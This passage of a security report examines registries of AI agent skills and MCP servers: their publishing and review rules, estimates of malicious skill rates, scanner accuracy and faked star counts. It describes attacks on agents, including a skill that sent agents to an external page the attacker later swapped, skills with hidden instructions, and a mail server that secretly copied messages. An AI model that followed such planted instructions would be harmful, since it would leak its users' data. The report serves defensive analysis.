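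Updates probably explain much of the difference. When an attacker takes over a popular package and releases a new version, thousands of automated builds download it within minutes. By contrast, few copies of a skill pick up later edits, as Seddik found, and few skills depend on other skills, so an attacker gains less by stealing a well-known skill author's account.

A new package on npm usually goes unnoticed until someone installs it by name or another package depends on it. On skills.sh and Hugging Face, a trending list can show an item from an unknown account to thousands of people within days, so an attacker with no track record has more to gain there.

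Some of the contrast may also come from differences in who collected the data and how. No study of AI registries yet matches the Databricks study, which used a single method and gave a download figure for every malicious item. The best-known AI cases come from firms that searched for bad uploads by new accounts. Captured accounts are harder to find this way because nearly everything they have published is fine, so AI registries may already have more captured identities than the reports suggest.

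If hubs for skills begin to update installed copies automatically, as npm projects often do, stealing a trusted author's account will become much more profitable. Checking that the publisher is who it claims to be would have protected people from the fake Privacy Filter, but it would not help against a stolen account. Everyone who installed the bad version of axios got it from the real publisher's account.

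## How do contribution policies differ?

Each registry's operator decides who may publish, how publishers prove who they are, and whether anyone reviews an item before others can install it. These rules vary far more than is apparent from the listing pages, and they change quickly. For example, ClawHub screened nothing at the start of February 2026, but it now holds back every release until its security checks finish.

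### The MCP Registry checks the name

A developer who has written a server that gives agents weather forecasts might upload it to npm as weather-mcp, then send the official MCP Registry a short description with the server's name, where to fetch it and how to start it. The name must begin with a reversed domain name, such as io.github.username for a GitHub account or com.example for example.com. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, only someone who proves control of that account or domain can publish under that name.

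On npm, anyone could take the unclaimed name postmark-mcp, but the MCP Registry requires publishers to prove they control Postmark's domain before listing a server under it. A publisher can still register a similar-looking domain, and SafeDep's *The State of MCP Registries*, an undated post by a security vendor, notes that typosquatting remains a problem. The registry's maintainers also don't examine the program that a listing describes.

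According to the documentation, the registry's maintainers rely on npm, PyPI and Docker Hub, a registry for packaged programs, to scan what they host. They also expect marketplaces that copy the registry's listings to add scans, ratings or a selection of their own. Gooding reported in 2025 that the working group chose this arrangement because the registry would hold no source code, and that it postponed its own defences to later versions.

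npm and PyPI let anyone with an account publish, and much of their detection of harmful packages happens after a package is available. A marketplace may scan servers but is not required to. A server can therefore pass from npm to the MCP Registry to a marketplace without anyone checking it, while each operator reasonably expects one of the others to do so.

Model Context Protocol's *Moderation policy* tells users of its registry to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but keep badly made servers and even ones with security vulnerabilities. They expect GitHub's MCP Registry to be moderated more closely. Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* says its own registry is still in preview. Anyone who finds a malicious server there has to report it both to the package registry that hosts it and on the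 project's GitHub page.

A server can stay listed on marketplaces after the registry removes it. Model Context Protocol's *Registry aggregators* suggests that marketplaces collect new data about once an hour and keep it in their own databases. When the registry's maintainers remove a server, they mark its entry as deleted, and each marketplace may then drop or keep it. A member of the team behind Microsoft's NuGet and Visual Studio Marketplace raised the issue in a project discussion, *Data replication model, and fast takedown of nasty servers*. A marketplace that checked only for new entries would continue to list a removed server.

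The design makes sense if people never use the registry directly. According to the documentation, developers of host applications, the programs in which people use MCP servers, should get servers from marketplaces instead. An agent that finds its own tools, as Mahesh Murag imagined, would then have to go through a marketplace, and its safety would depend on how well that marketplace filtered them.

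SafeDep also found about 64.7 million server entries in the registry that led to only 1,691 distinct packages. It explained that many developers had set their build systems to publish automatically, so the same server appeared repeatedly.

The larger number is hard to accept at face value. It implies about 38,000 entries per package, and the registry had been open for only a few months, so developers would have had to publish the average package hundreds of times a day. SafeDep also reports that developers could publish the same version repeatedly, but the project's FAQ requires a new version string for each update. Perhaps the rule changed, or the count includes duplicates. The smaller number is more useful in any case, because a marketplace that copied every entry could have advertised millions of listings while offering fewer than two thousand downloadable programs.

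### Who may publish, and under whose name

skills.sh has no submission step. Its installer accepts any public code repository, and a skill joins the listing once somebody has installed it, so the only identity on display is the GitHub account that holds the files. Hugging Face, npm and PyPI at least require the publisher to open an account with them.

ClawHub began in much the same way, letting anyone publish who had a GitHub account at least a week old. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* still describes the marketplace as "open to publishing", but ClawHub now checks daily for abusive publishers, who may automatically lose their accounts if they ignore a warning. Such checks might have caught the user who published more than 300 malicious skills.

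Under the current rules in OpenClaw's *Publishing*, only an account with access to the @openclaw owner can publish a plugin whose name begins with @openclaw. An organization that finds its name taken can ask the staff to intervene. Publishers may label their skills with their own topics, but ClawHub rejects 16 words that would look like the operator's judgment, including "official", "audited", "curated" and "verified". This closes one easy way to fake approval, but publishers can still make claims in the description, which is a separate field.

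Anthropic's directory lists connectors and plugins, with different rules for each. A connector is an MCP server that runs on its developer's computers and that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, reaches over the internet. Anyone on a paid Claude plan can submit one, though on team plans an owner has to do it. The developer fills in a company name and website, but Anthropic asks for no proof that the developer owns the domain. Its policy requires developers to verify that they control the addresses their software uses, but Anthropic relies on their word for this. For plugins, Anthropic checks with GitHub whether the submitter's account can change the repository that holds the plugin. This stops a stranger from submitting someone else's repository, but not from copying the files into a new one.

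OpenAI asks for the most proof among the AI companies. Its plugin directory serves ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, and the person or business behind each plugin must first pass an identity check. According to OpenAI's *Submit plugins*, reviewers compare this identity with the name, website, support contact and privacy policy in the listing. If the plugin connects to an MCP server, OpenAI also requires the developer to place a code at a set address on the server's domain, according to its *Upload and submit your plugin*.

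Linux distributions, which assemble a complete operating system from other people's software, restrict publishing further. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that Debian and Fedora accept source code only from vetted packagers and then build the installable files on their own machines. A program's author usually isn't the person who adds it to Debian, so two parties stand between the author and the user, one of them a named person the project has already vetted.

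### What the check covers

Some operators check the exact files that users will receive. ClawHub stores a new release as "pending" and keeps it out of search and downloads until it passes the scanners. It doesn't publish the release if the scanners find malicious content, repeatedly fail or time out. Anthropic checks one commit of a plugin, which is a fixed snapshot of its repository, and keeps offering the last published version until a newer one passes. Either practice would have caught an attacker who altered the listed files, provided that the scanner recognized the change. Neither practice covers web pages that agents read when following instructions in the files.

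A hosted server has no file to freeze, so its developer can change the program at any time, and users connect to the new version without downloading anything. Anthropic's *Connector verification* warns that a connector's developer can change its tools at any time. OpenAI scans each listed server every day. If the scan flags a change to a tool's description, OpenAI keeps the approved description in use. A new tool stays unavailable until it passes the scan.

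This works well for a tool that suddenly asks for passwords, since its declaration would have to change. But the process appears to rely on what the server declares about its tools. When postmark-mcp added a line to copy every email, the tool's description would not have needed to change, because it still sent email. A daily scan would probably have found nothing to hold. Only someone who sent a test message and checked where it went, or who could read the program, would have noticed the copying.

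Later versions often get less scrutiny than the first. By default, a reviewer at Anthropic publishes each plugin version that has passed the scan. Anthropic can relax this for a particular plugin, so that only the first version needs a reviewer and later ones go live automatically after a scan. This saves reviewers' time, but a publisher could add something harmful later, as postmark-mcp's did. OpenAI requires a new package, with its own checks and review, when a plugin's skills or description change.

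skills.sh shows audits from the security firms Gen, Socket and Snyk. Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh* explains that a skill they flag as malicious disappears from the leaderboard and from search, but anyone with a direct link can still reach it and sees a warning. Vercel announced no schedule for repeat audits. The altered Paperclip skills stayed on the site for three weeks, so either nobody audited them again in that time or the new audits missed the change.

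### What operators promise

Platforms' promises about safety don't always match their checks. When Vercel introduced its audits, it said they help developers "use skills with confidence". OpenClaw's *Security Audits* is more careful, describing its audits as strong signals of safety but not guarantees. A "Pass" means that the audit found no visible issue above low risk, and ClawHub omits low-confidence findings from the public summary.

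An earlier Anthropic FAQ called the connector directory "a trusted place to discover quality MCP servers". Anthropic now separates listings by level of review. Connectors marked "Community" have passed automated checks, and Claude reminds users before they connect that nobody has reviewed the connector in depth. Connectors with a check mark are "Verified", which means Anthropic has reviewed them for quality and security. But Anthropic's guide to the directory says, "Verification isn't a security audit", a distinction that users may miss if they see only the check mark.

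The labels are still an improvement because they let users tell a scan from a review. But the same company's assistant, Claude, can suggest any listed connector during a conversation, including Community ones, and users may give its suggestion more weight than the label.

OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* explains that selected plugins receive a "Verified" badge after a review for quality, reliability and usefulness, and that the badge doesn't replace a customer's own privacy or security review. Elsewhere, "verified" can refer to ownership of a name in the MCP Registry, a review for quality and security at Anthropic, or, in Google's model catalog, a successful test that a model runs.

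The table sets out the rules side by side.

| Collection | Who may add an item | Proof of identity | Check before listing | What the check covers | Updates | What a listing means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | Anyone with a GitHub account or a domain | Control of the account or domain | Name and format only | The publisher's name | Same proof, no code scan | Almost no moderation |
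| skills.sh | Anyone with a public repository | The GitHub account name | None required; automatic audits hide flagged skills | The repository's files | No announced schedule for repeat audits | Audit results are there to help users decide |
| ClawHub | Anyone with an account | Account login; plugin names must match their owner | Automated security checks | The exact release | Every release goes through the checks | A safety signal without a guarantee |
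| Anthropic, connectors | Paid Claude users | Company details, no domain proof | Automatic scan, with human review for some | The server as submitted | Developer can change tools at any time | Community or Verified, depending on the review |
| Anthropic, plugins | Paid Claude users | Power to change the GitHub repository | Security scan; a reviewer publishes by default | One commit | A scan for each new version | Meets Anthropic's directory standards |
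| OpenAI plugin directory | Verified people and businesses | Identity check, plus a domain check for servers | Scans and a review team | One package; for servers, the declared tools | New review for packages, daily scans for servers | Meets a minimum standard |
| Hugging Face | Anyone with an account | Account login | No human review; automatic file scans | Uploaded files | New files can go live without review | Users should judge the publisher |
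| npm and PyPI | Anyone with an account | Account login or trusted publishing | No human review | The exact file, through npm's signature or PyPI's published hash | New versions go live like the first | The file is the one that somebody uploaded |
| Debian and Fedora | Vetted packagers | Standing in the project | Packager handles the source; the project builds it | The signed, finished package | Same route as the first version | The project built it from a packager's source |

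### Publish openly and filter downstream

People who favour open registries point out that before the MCP Registry existed, developers of AI applications found servers by scraping web pages or copying one another's lists, and often missed some. In a GitHub comment quoted by Gooding, Toby Padilla, a maintainer of the registry, described it as a base on which other services can add value and compared it with MusicBrainz, a volunteer-maintained music catalogue. If one open index holds everything, a bank can filter it strictly, a hobbyist can filter it loosely, and a researcher can study all of it, including malicious entries, whereas a gatekeeper would impose one standard on all of them.

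Open registries also promise little about the components they list. Someone who knows that nobody has checked a component has no reason to trust it just because it is listed, so in principle the registry with the weakest checks could launder reputation the least.

People choosing a component may not see the registry's warning about moderation, because it is on a policy page and marketplaces that copy an entry needn't copy the warning. The registry's maintainers also call it official and count Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft among its backers, so people who never read the policy have good reasons to overestimate the registry.

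Open registries also need someone to filter packages after publication. PyPI is the best argument for the open approach, because defenders there caught the Paperclip attacker's packages within hours. An open registry without PyPI's volunteers and security firms publishes packages without that filtering. Review takes the same effort before or after publication, but after publication it falls to people outside the registry, who may never do it.

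### Review before listing

The argument for review is that one careful check can protect every later user. ClawHub now blocks any release that the scanners recognize as malicious before it reaches users. In January, such a release would have stayed available until somebody complained. Reviewers can also enforce rules that malware scanners aren't built to test. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* ban advertising, descriptions that steer the model away from competing plugins, and plugins that mainly serve as unofficial connectors to another company's service. A reviewer who applied the last rule would have rejected postmark-mcp on its first day, while its code was still clean, because its publisher was not Postmark.

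The usual objection to review is its cost. At ten minutes each, reading the roughly 6,600 repositories that people add to Hugging Face every day would occupy about 140 people full time, and ten minutes is very little time to examine a model that may misbehave only on one phrase. An operator could instead review the most popular models. The top 200 account for about half of all downloads, and spending a week on each would occupy four or five people for a year. But an item can become popular before anyone has reviewed it. The fake Privacy Filter reached first place in under 18 hours, so reviewers would have to examine an item as it began to climb, and the operator might have to keep it off the trending list until they had finished.

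OpenAI has developers do part of the review work. A developer whose plugin connects to a server has to supply five test cases in which the plugin should work, three in which it should decline, a video, and a demonstration account with sample data. A software company can do this easily, but someone who wrote a small tool over a weekend may decide not to bother. The rule against unofficial connectors also excludes some hobbyists. If a volunteer writes a good connector for a public library that has no plans to make one, the rule keeps it out and library users go without a connector.

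The tools lost to strict contribution rules are rarely counted, because people never submit them. The loss could be large, since much of what independent developers share on Hugging Face adapts other people's models, which a strict rule on official publishers would forbid. Debian has managed a similar trade-off for decades by letting vetted packagers add programs on their developers' behalf, so the developer of a small tool needs no standing in the project, only a packager who finds the tool useful. No large collection of agent skills seems to have copied this arrangement.

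Critics also argue that review creates false assurance, because people stop checking items that somebody else has checked. Suppose that reviewers stop eight of ten malicious skills, and users of the reviewed collection trust the remaining two completely. Users of an open collection face all ten, so they are safer only if their own caution stops more than eight. The evidence from ClawHub and from AIR's experiment suggests that this is unlikely. False assurance does more damage when it changes how people use an item. For example, a company might keep unreviewed skills away from its payroll system but give reviewed ones access, and the two malicious skills that reviewers missed could then do more harm than all ten would have done without that access.

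A maintainer merged AIR's skill, which is the strongest evidence against relying on human review. Nothing in the file looked wrong, so reading it more slowly would hardly have helped, but other kinds of rule might have. Anthropic's directory policy forbids software that directs Claude to pull behavioural instructions from outside sources while it works, which is close to what AIR's skill did. But legitimate skills often send agents to documentation pages. Applying the rule to every such link would exclude many good skills, and making an exception for documentation would have let AIR's skill through.

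OpenAI's domain check would not have stopped AIR, because the firm owned the misleading address. The identity check might have. AIR would have had to submit under its own verified name, and a reviewer who compared that name with a web address containing "stitch" would have had reason to ask why a security company was hosting documentation for a Google product. It is unclear whether a busy reviewer would have asked. AIR's result is strong evidence against quick merges on GitHub, but weaker evidence against reviews that begin by checking who the publisher is.

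Even very demanding collections sometimes distribute malicious code. *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), from the security consulting firm Trail of Bits, cites the backdoor in the xz-utils compression tools as a classic case of distributed files differing from the public source. The altered version reached test releases of Debian and Fedora in 2024. Both had vetted packagers and sound build machines, but the files they built from were already compromised.

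### Let each organization run its own collection

Trail of Bits doubts that either public approach is adequate. It advises against using skills.sh, ClawHub and similar marketplaces for agents that handle sensitive work, and recommends that organizations curate their own collections for their employees and agents. It has some interest in this recommendation because it maintains a curated set of skills that it suggests as a starting point, but its reasoning doesn't depend on that interest.

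An organization has much less to review than a public registry. An insurance office may need thirty skills out of more than a million. It can pin each one to an exact version, decide who may add or update them, and check things that a public reviewer can't, such as whether a translation model can handle its own claim forms. If the reviewers make a mistake, it affects their own colleagues.

Organizations can already manage their own collections of AI components. The Model Context Protocol project publishes a specification that companies can use to run private registries. Anthropic supports plugins that an organization manages itself. ChatGPT gives each workspace its own plugin directory, where administrators decide which plugins each role may install. Members of Enterprise workspaces can't upload plugins unless an administrator allows it.

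The main drawback is duplicated work. If a thousand companies each spend an hour on each of the same thirty skills, they use 30,000 hours on work that a shared reviewer could do in thirty. A small firm may have nobody able to do it at all. In practice many organizations will start with somebody else's selection, which brings back the original problem. ChatGPT administrators can import a whole marketplace from a public GitHub repository and have it update every day. With that setting, they also import whatever the repository's maintainers merge later. AIR's skill got into its marketplace through such a merge.

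Employees may also read more into an internal listing than the administrators intended. If IT approves a plugin only because it works with the company's login system, an employee in a hurry may still see "approved by IT" and trust the plugin's financial advice. ClawHub's skill with the hidden commission links could have passed that kind of review.

An organization can reduce both problems by recording what it checked, importing by exact version, and turning off automatic updates for anything that touches sensitive data. It then has to install security fixes by hand and will sometimes do so late. Many of the marketers and designers whom AIR's advertisement targeted have no department to do this for them. Freelancers among them will keep choosing from the public directories, and their safety depends on how those directories decide what to accept.

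## How much does a listing or a clean scan tell you?

In early 2026, researchers published estimates of the share of skills in public registries that are malicious, and the highest was about 75 times the lowest. Koi found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub (12%), and two weeks later 824 among more than 10,700 (about 8%). Snyk confirmed 76 among 3,984 (1.9%), and Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 among 98,380 (0.16%). The estimates differ partly because the researchers looked in different places and counted different things.

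### Why the counts differ

One attacker accounts for most of the gap. Of Koi's 341 malicious skills, 335 came from the ClawHavoc campaign, and without them the rate would be 6 in 2,522, or 0.24%. Liu and colleagues' set also has a dominant attacker, who made 85 of the 157 skills. Without those, their rate is 0.07%, and the gap between the two studies shrinks to about threefold. Anyone who picked a ClawHub skill at random that week still had a 12% chance of getting a malicious one. But that figure mostly reflects one attacker's activity in a small, new registry, so it is a poor guide to other registries or months.

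Koi and Snyk examined the same registry within days of each other, so the difference between their counts must come from their methods. Snyk's scanners found at least one critical problem in 534 of the 3,984 skills (13.4%). According to its technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, staff did not have time to read every flagged skill, so the 76 they confirmed are a minimum. With more time they would probably have confirmed more, though nobody can say how many. Koi counted all the skills that shared the campaign's tactics and says a researcher validated each one. Four of the eight malicious skills that Snyk listed as still available also appear by name on Koi's list. Both firms sell protection against such skills.

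Liu and colleagues studied two aggregators rather than ClawHub, and they counted only skills that misbehaved in a short test and that two reviewers then judged malicious. When they rechecked a sample of the unconfirmed skills, 1.9% were attacks that the test had missed. That share would add about 80 skills overall and raise the rate to 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not fired. If all such skills were malicious, the rate would be about 4%. The true rate is probably far lower, since code that didn't run in a test is often harmless, but the estimate depends heavily on how researchers classify code that nobody has seen run.

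The number of malicious skills found also depends on the definition of "malicious". Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, rechecked whether each of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues had labelled malicious was meant to compromise the user. They confirmed 95, judged 34 to be benign, and put the other 28 in between. Liu and colleagues had taken the removal of all 157 as support for their labels, but a maintainer may delete a doubtful skill to be safe. Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, found 131 malicious skills in three marketplaces, or 211 counting offensive tools, such as hacking aids, that don't harm the person who installs them.

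Copies also inflate some totals. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 81% of them from two accounts. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates, only 193 remained, and they confirmed 148 of those. The full count is useful for estimating the risk to a person choosing at random, who could land on any copy, but the deduplicated count is better for judging how many different attacks a scanner has to recognize.

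The share of malicious skills on ClawHub has fallen since February. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) reports 627 malicious skills in a snapshot from 20 April, of which only 23 were still identifiable in the registry's records by mid-July. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues published a dataset of the registry's own automated verdicts, which labelled 206 skills malicious at the end of May. By then ClawHub had begun scanning and removing skills, and it was more than 20 times larger than when Koi first examined it.

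| Source | Where and when (2026) | Malicious skills | Share | How confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | ClawHub, start of February | 341 of 2,857 | 12% | A researcher checked each finding |
| Koi, update | ClawHub, mid-February | 824 of over 10,700 | About 8% | Koi's continued scanning |
| Snyk | ClawHub, early February | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% | Staff read some of the flagged skills |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | ClawHub, April | 627 of 66,157 | 0.95% | Program analysis, test runs and manual review |
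| Koc and colleagues | ClawHub, end of May | 206 of 67,453 | 0.3% | The registry's automated verdict |
| Liu and colleagues | Two aggregators, January | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% | Test runs and two reviewers |
| Etteib and colleagues | Three marketplaces, by June | 131 of about 134,000 | 0.1% | Reviewers read 359 flagged skills |

All of these are shares of listings, which can differ greatly from a user's chance of installing a malicious skill. A registry could have hundreds of malicious skills that nobody installs, or a single one at the top of its rankings that many people install.

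### What a pass adds

Suppose that a share *p* of the skills in a registry is bad, and that a scanner passes bad skills with probability *b* and good ones with probability *g*. Among the skills that pass, the share of bad ones is

*pb* / (*pb* + (1 − *p*)*g*)

The fraction divides the number of bad skills that pass by the number of all skills that pass. In an invented example, 2% of skills are bad (*p*), 40% of bad skills pass (*b*) and 95% of good skills pass (*g*). Of 10,000 skills, 200 are bad and 80 of those pass, while 9,310 of the 9,800 good ones pass. The chance that a passed skill is bad is therefore 80 in 9,390, or 0.85%. The scan has cut the risk by more than half, but about one in 117 passed skills is still bad.

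The benefit of a pass depends on how far *b* falls below *g*. If the two are equal, the risk after a pass is still *p*. This is the case on skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which run no scanner, so a listing there provides no evidence about a skill's safety beyond the site's general rate.

*b* and *g* are also roughly equal when a check tests the wrong property. ClawHub scanned the financial-advice skill for malware, but the problem was that its advice earned the publisher hidden commissions. A user who trusts that advice because of the scan treats *b* as lower than *g* when it isn't, and much of reputation laundering consists of this mistake.

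The invented case assumes that each author submits a skill once, but an attacker whose skill fails can alter it and try again. If every new version had an independent 40% chance of passing, five attempts would succeed 92% of the time and nine attempts 99%. As *b* approaches 100%, all 200 bad skills get through alongside the 9,310 good ones, and the risk is 2.1%. That is slightly worse than having no scanner, because the scanner has kept out only good skills whose authors gave up.

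Attackers may be able to check privately whether a component will pass, because several of the scanners that registries use are open source. The most expensive scanner in Yang and colleagues' tests cost about 55 cents per skill. Unless an operator limits attempts or keeps part of the test secret, a determined attacker could revise a component until it passes and only then submit it.

Many attackers are less careful, and mass production can make their components easier to detect. The ClawHavoc skills used nearly identical tactics, so a scanner that recognized one would probably have caught most of the rest, but it could also have missed hundreds if it didn't recognize the tactics. For campaigns like this, an average value of *b* doesn't show that a given scanner will come close to catching either all of the components or none.

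### How often scanners miss

Yang and colleagues measured *b* and *g* by running six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. ClawHub's rule-based engine blocked none of the benign skills but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. The best detector overall was skill-vetter, a community tool that no registry in the study used. With one of the three language models tested, it missed 7.0% of the malicious skills and blocked 6.3% of the benign ones. Cisco's scanner, using the same model, missed fewer malicious skills but blocked many more benign ones.

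A scanner's detection rate also depends heavily on which malicious skills it is tested on. Guo and colleagues generated 3,214 malicious skills by computer, checked in a sealed environment that each worked as intended, and combined them with 703 real ones. VirusTotal caught 21.6% of the whole collection but 87.9% of the real skills. Most of the real skills delivered malware to the user's computer, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those. It caught only 9.1% of the 33 real skills that mainly stole credentials.

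The table applies the updating rule to these results, again assuming that 2% of all skills are bad.

| Check | Bad skills missed | Good skills blocked | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 2.0% |
| ClawHub's rule-based engine | 92.6% | 0% | 1.9% |
| VirusTotal, full test collection | 78.4% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| VirusTotal, real skills only | 12.1% | 0.1% | 0.25% |
| skill-vetter | 7.0% | 6.3% | 0.15% |
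| Cisco's scanner with a language model | 4.9% | 17.8% | 0.12% |

The Cisco scanner has the best result in the last column, but nine out of ten of its alarms would be false. Among 10,000 skills, it would flag about 1,740 good ones and 190 bad ones. An operator that blocked everything it flagged would lose many honest authors.

Registries often show warnings without blocking the skill, and the warnings can become too common to be useful. Yang and colleagues found that NVIDIA's scanner advised against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills it examined. Holzbauer and colleagues reported that the marketplaces' own scanners flagged 46.8% of skills on ClawHub, 23.0% on skills.sh and 6.0% on SkillsDirectory. Users who see warnings on nearly half of skills will probably learn to ignore them, even the correct ones.

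Many false alarms come from ordinary behaviour. In Yang and colleagues' sample, 36% of the findings behind false alarms concerned access to credentials or to files and settings on the user's computer. One detector blocked a skill that makes phone calls because it sent an access key to the phone service, which is how the service identifies its customers. A rule that checks only whether a skill sends keys would flag both this and theft.

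The most thorough detectors often found the harmful instructions but then classified them as harmless or outside their task. This accounted for 151 of skill-vetter's 177 misses across the three models, and for 324 of the 412 misses by AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner from Tencent that ClawHub uses. When the researchers revised skill-vetter's instructions, its average score rose in eight of nine test settings, so some of the weakness may be easy to fix.

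None of these rates covers a change made after the scan, such as AIR's replacement of the page that its skill linked to.

### When scanners disagree

A registry may run several scanners in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Koc and colleagues, who include people from NVIDIA and the foundation behind ClawHub, compared three scanners on 67,453 skills at the end of May 2026. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware. A static analyser searches for suspicious patterns in text and code. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses a language model to judge whether a skill requests too much power or hides what it does.

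The three scanners seldom flagged the same skills. For any two scanners, both flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged. All three agreed in flagging only 468 skills, or 0.69% of all the skills scanned. Of the 35,600 skills with at least one flag, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner.

The 10.4% overlap partly reflects the scanners' different thresholds. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills and the static analyser 4,434, so the overlap could have been at most 13.5%, even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that the static analyser did. It flagged 79% of them. Thresholds are a weaker explanation for the disagreement between VirusTotal and the static analyser, which flagged similar numbers of skills but had only 586 in common. About 340 would be expected by chance.

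Low overlap does not prove that the scanners are inaccurate. If two scanners both caught all 200 bad skills in a registry of 10,000, and each also flagged a random 5% of the good ones, they would agree on only about 225 of the 1,155 skills that either flagged, or 19%. When bad skills are rare, most flags are false alarms, and there is little reason for two scanners to raise the same ones.

Scanners can also disagree because they check for different things. SkillSpector gave its highest risk score to a skill that copies a user's meeting notes to local files, using the login on the user's own computer. The registry's final verdict was "clean". Both results can be right, since the skill handles sensitive material and does so openly.

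Agreement between scanners doesn't prove they are accurate either. Every scanner AIR tried passed AIR's skill. Koc and colleagues don't say which scanner is correct, because a language model, not human reviewers, produced the verdicts in their dataset. They do contrast VirusTotal, which flagged 72.8% of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, with SkillSpector, which flagged 6.8%. But only 14 of the 206 had a SkillSpector result, and it flagged all 14, so the low figure reflects missing coverage rather than its judgment.

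Measuring the scanners' accuracy requires people to judge the skills without seeing the scanners' results. Xiong and Zhang (2026) did this in *After the Party* for 180 ClawHub skills, drawn from 276 whose files they could match exactly to the scanned versions. Two reviewers decided whether each skill raised a definite concern that deserved human attention, a broader standard than malice. Of the skills that met this standard, the language-model scanner flagged 61%, VirusTotal 25% and the static analyser 22%.

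The published rates imply that about 39% of the pool deserved attention. Among skills that all three scanners had cleared, 24% still did. If the scanners had missed things independently of each other, that figure would have been about 18%, so they probably tend to miss some of the same things. That is a reason not to treat three passes as three separate pieces of evidence. The pool is small and is not a random sample of ClawHub, and these percentages don't directly measure malware.

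### Were the most popular skills safer?

The best evidence that a selected list can be safer than an open registry comes from Snyk. In February 2026 it ran the same scanners on all the ClawHub skills it had collected and on the 100 most used skills on skills.sh.

| Finding | skills.sh, top 100 | ClawHub, all skills |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden or deceptive instructions (critical) | 0% | 2.6% |
| Malicious code (critical) | 0% | 5.3% |
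| Suspicious downloads (critical) | 0% | 10.9% |
| Careless handling of credentials | 5% | 7.1% |
| Use of untrusted outside content | 9% | 17.7% |

If the top 100 had had ClawHub's overall rate of critical findings, 13.4%, the chance of finding none would have been less than one in a million, so the scanners really did flag the two groups at different rates. The evidence about malicious skills is much weaker, because at the 1.9% rate that Snyk confirmed on ClawHub, a random 100 skills would contain no malicious ones about 15% of the time.

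Snyk's critical detectors raised no alarms on the top 100 skills. Snyk reported this as an absence of false alarms, which assumes that the skills are legitimate, and also took it as a sign that popular skills are better, which assumes that the detectors are accurate. The same result can't establish both that the detectors are accurate and that the skills are good.

The comparison is also between the top of one registry and the whole of another, as Snyk itself cautions. The top 100 skills on ClawHub would have been a fairer comparison. The list doesn't show what careful review can achieve either, because skills.sh ranks skills by use and nobody had selected these for safety. Within skills.sh, Holzbauer and colleagues counted flags from several scanners, including Snyk's, and found that skills with more than 1,000 installs were flagged only slightly less often than skills in general.

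By July 2026 the copied Paperclip skills were on the skills.sh trending list, and the most popular of them eventually showed nearly 300,000 installs each. They may well have also reached the top 100 of the separate list of most used skills, though this is unclear. In March only 755 of the 62,219 skills that Holzbauer and colleagues tallied on the site had more than 1,000 installs, so 300,000 would have been exceptional even after several months of growth. If the six leading copies were all in the top 100 after the attacker altered them on 11 July, at least 6% of that list was malicious.

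Nobody appears to have repeated Snyk's scan that month. A second scan could easily have reported no critical findings in the top 100 while the malicious skills were in it, because the harmful steps were in a separate guide and the altered skills stayed up for three weeks despite the site's audits.

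## Can stars, downloads and rankings be trusted?

The copied Paperclip skills showed a large install count as they climbed the skills.sh trending list, and nobody has established how many of those installs came from real users. Most collections show a similar count next to each item and use it to decide which items people see first.

| Signal | What raises it | What it describes | What faking it takes |
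|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars | A click from a GitHub account | A whole repository | About $0.10 to $2 a star from a seller, or nothing if a component borrows another repository's stars |
| Hugging Face likes | A click from a Hugging Face account | One model, dataset or application | A supply of accounts |
| Downloads and installs | A request for the files | Usually one component | Repeated requests from a script, if the registry doesn't filter them out |
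| Search or trending position | A formula that combines other signals | One component | Faking whichever signals the formula uses |

None of these numbers describes the publisher, although people may read a high one as a sign that the publisher is reliable.

### Six million suspected stars

*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) looks for fake stars among the 326 million in the public record of GitHub activity from July 2019 to December 2024. One of the researchers works for Socket, which uses their detector to alert its customers.

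People who sell stars have to deliver them on time from accounts they control, which leaves two kinds of trace. Some accounts star one repository and then do almost nothing else. Others act as a group. To find these groups, the detector looked for at least 50 accounts and ten repositories, with each repository starred by at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. Honest users can produce either pattern by chance, and fake accounts also star famous projects to look normal. The researchers therefore counted a repository as having run a campaign only if suspected stars were more than a tenth of all the stars it had ever received and, in at least one month, numbered more than 50 and made up over half of that month's total.

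They found about 6 million suspected fake stars. After the extra conditions, 18,617 repositories remained, with 3.81 million suspected stars from about 301,000 accounts.

Nobody can tell whether a single star is fake by looking at it, so the researchers tested the detector indirectly. It found 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign that had used fake stars. In a second test, 90% of the repositories with fake-star campaigns were gone from GitHub when the researchers checked, compared with 5% of a random sample. This test is weaker, because GitHub would also delete a malicious repository whose stars were genuine.

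Most of the vanished repositories had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. The researchers infer that these repositories existed mainly to spread malware, but they could not inspect the files. Of the surviving repositories they examined, 23% were spam or phishing. AI projects were the next largest group at 17%, and many of these were academic papers or startup products.

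Suspected fake stars never made up more than about 1% of all stars in a month, so the total for a large, long-established project is probably mostly real. Totals for small projects are more doubtful. In July 2024, 16.7% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had run a fake-star campaign. The count ends ten months before Anthropic introduced agent skills, so it doesn't measure how many skill authors have bought stars since.

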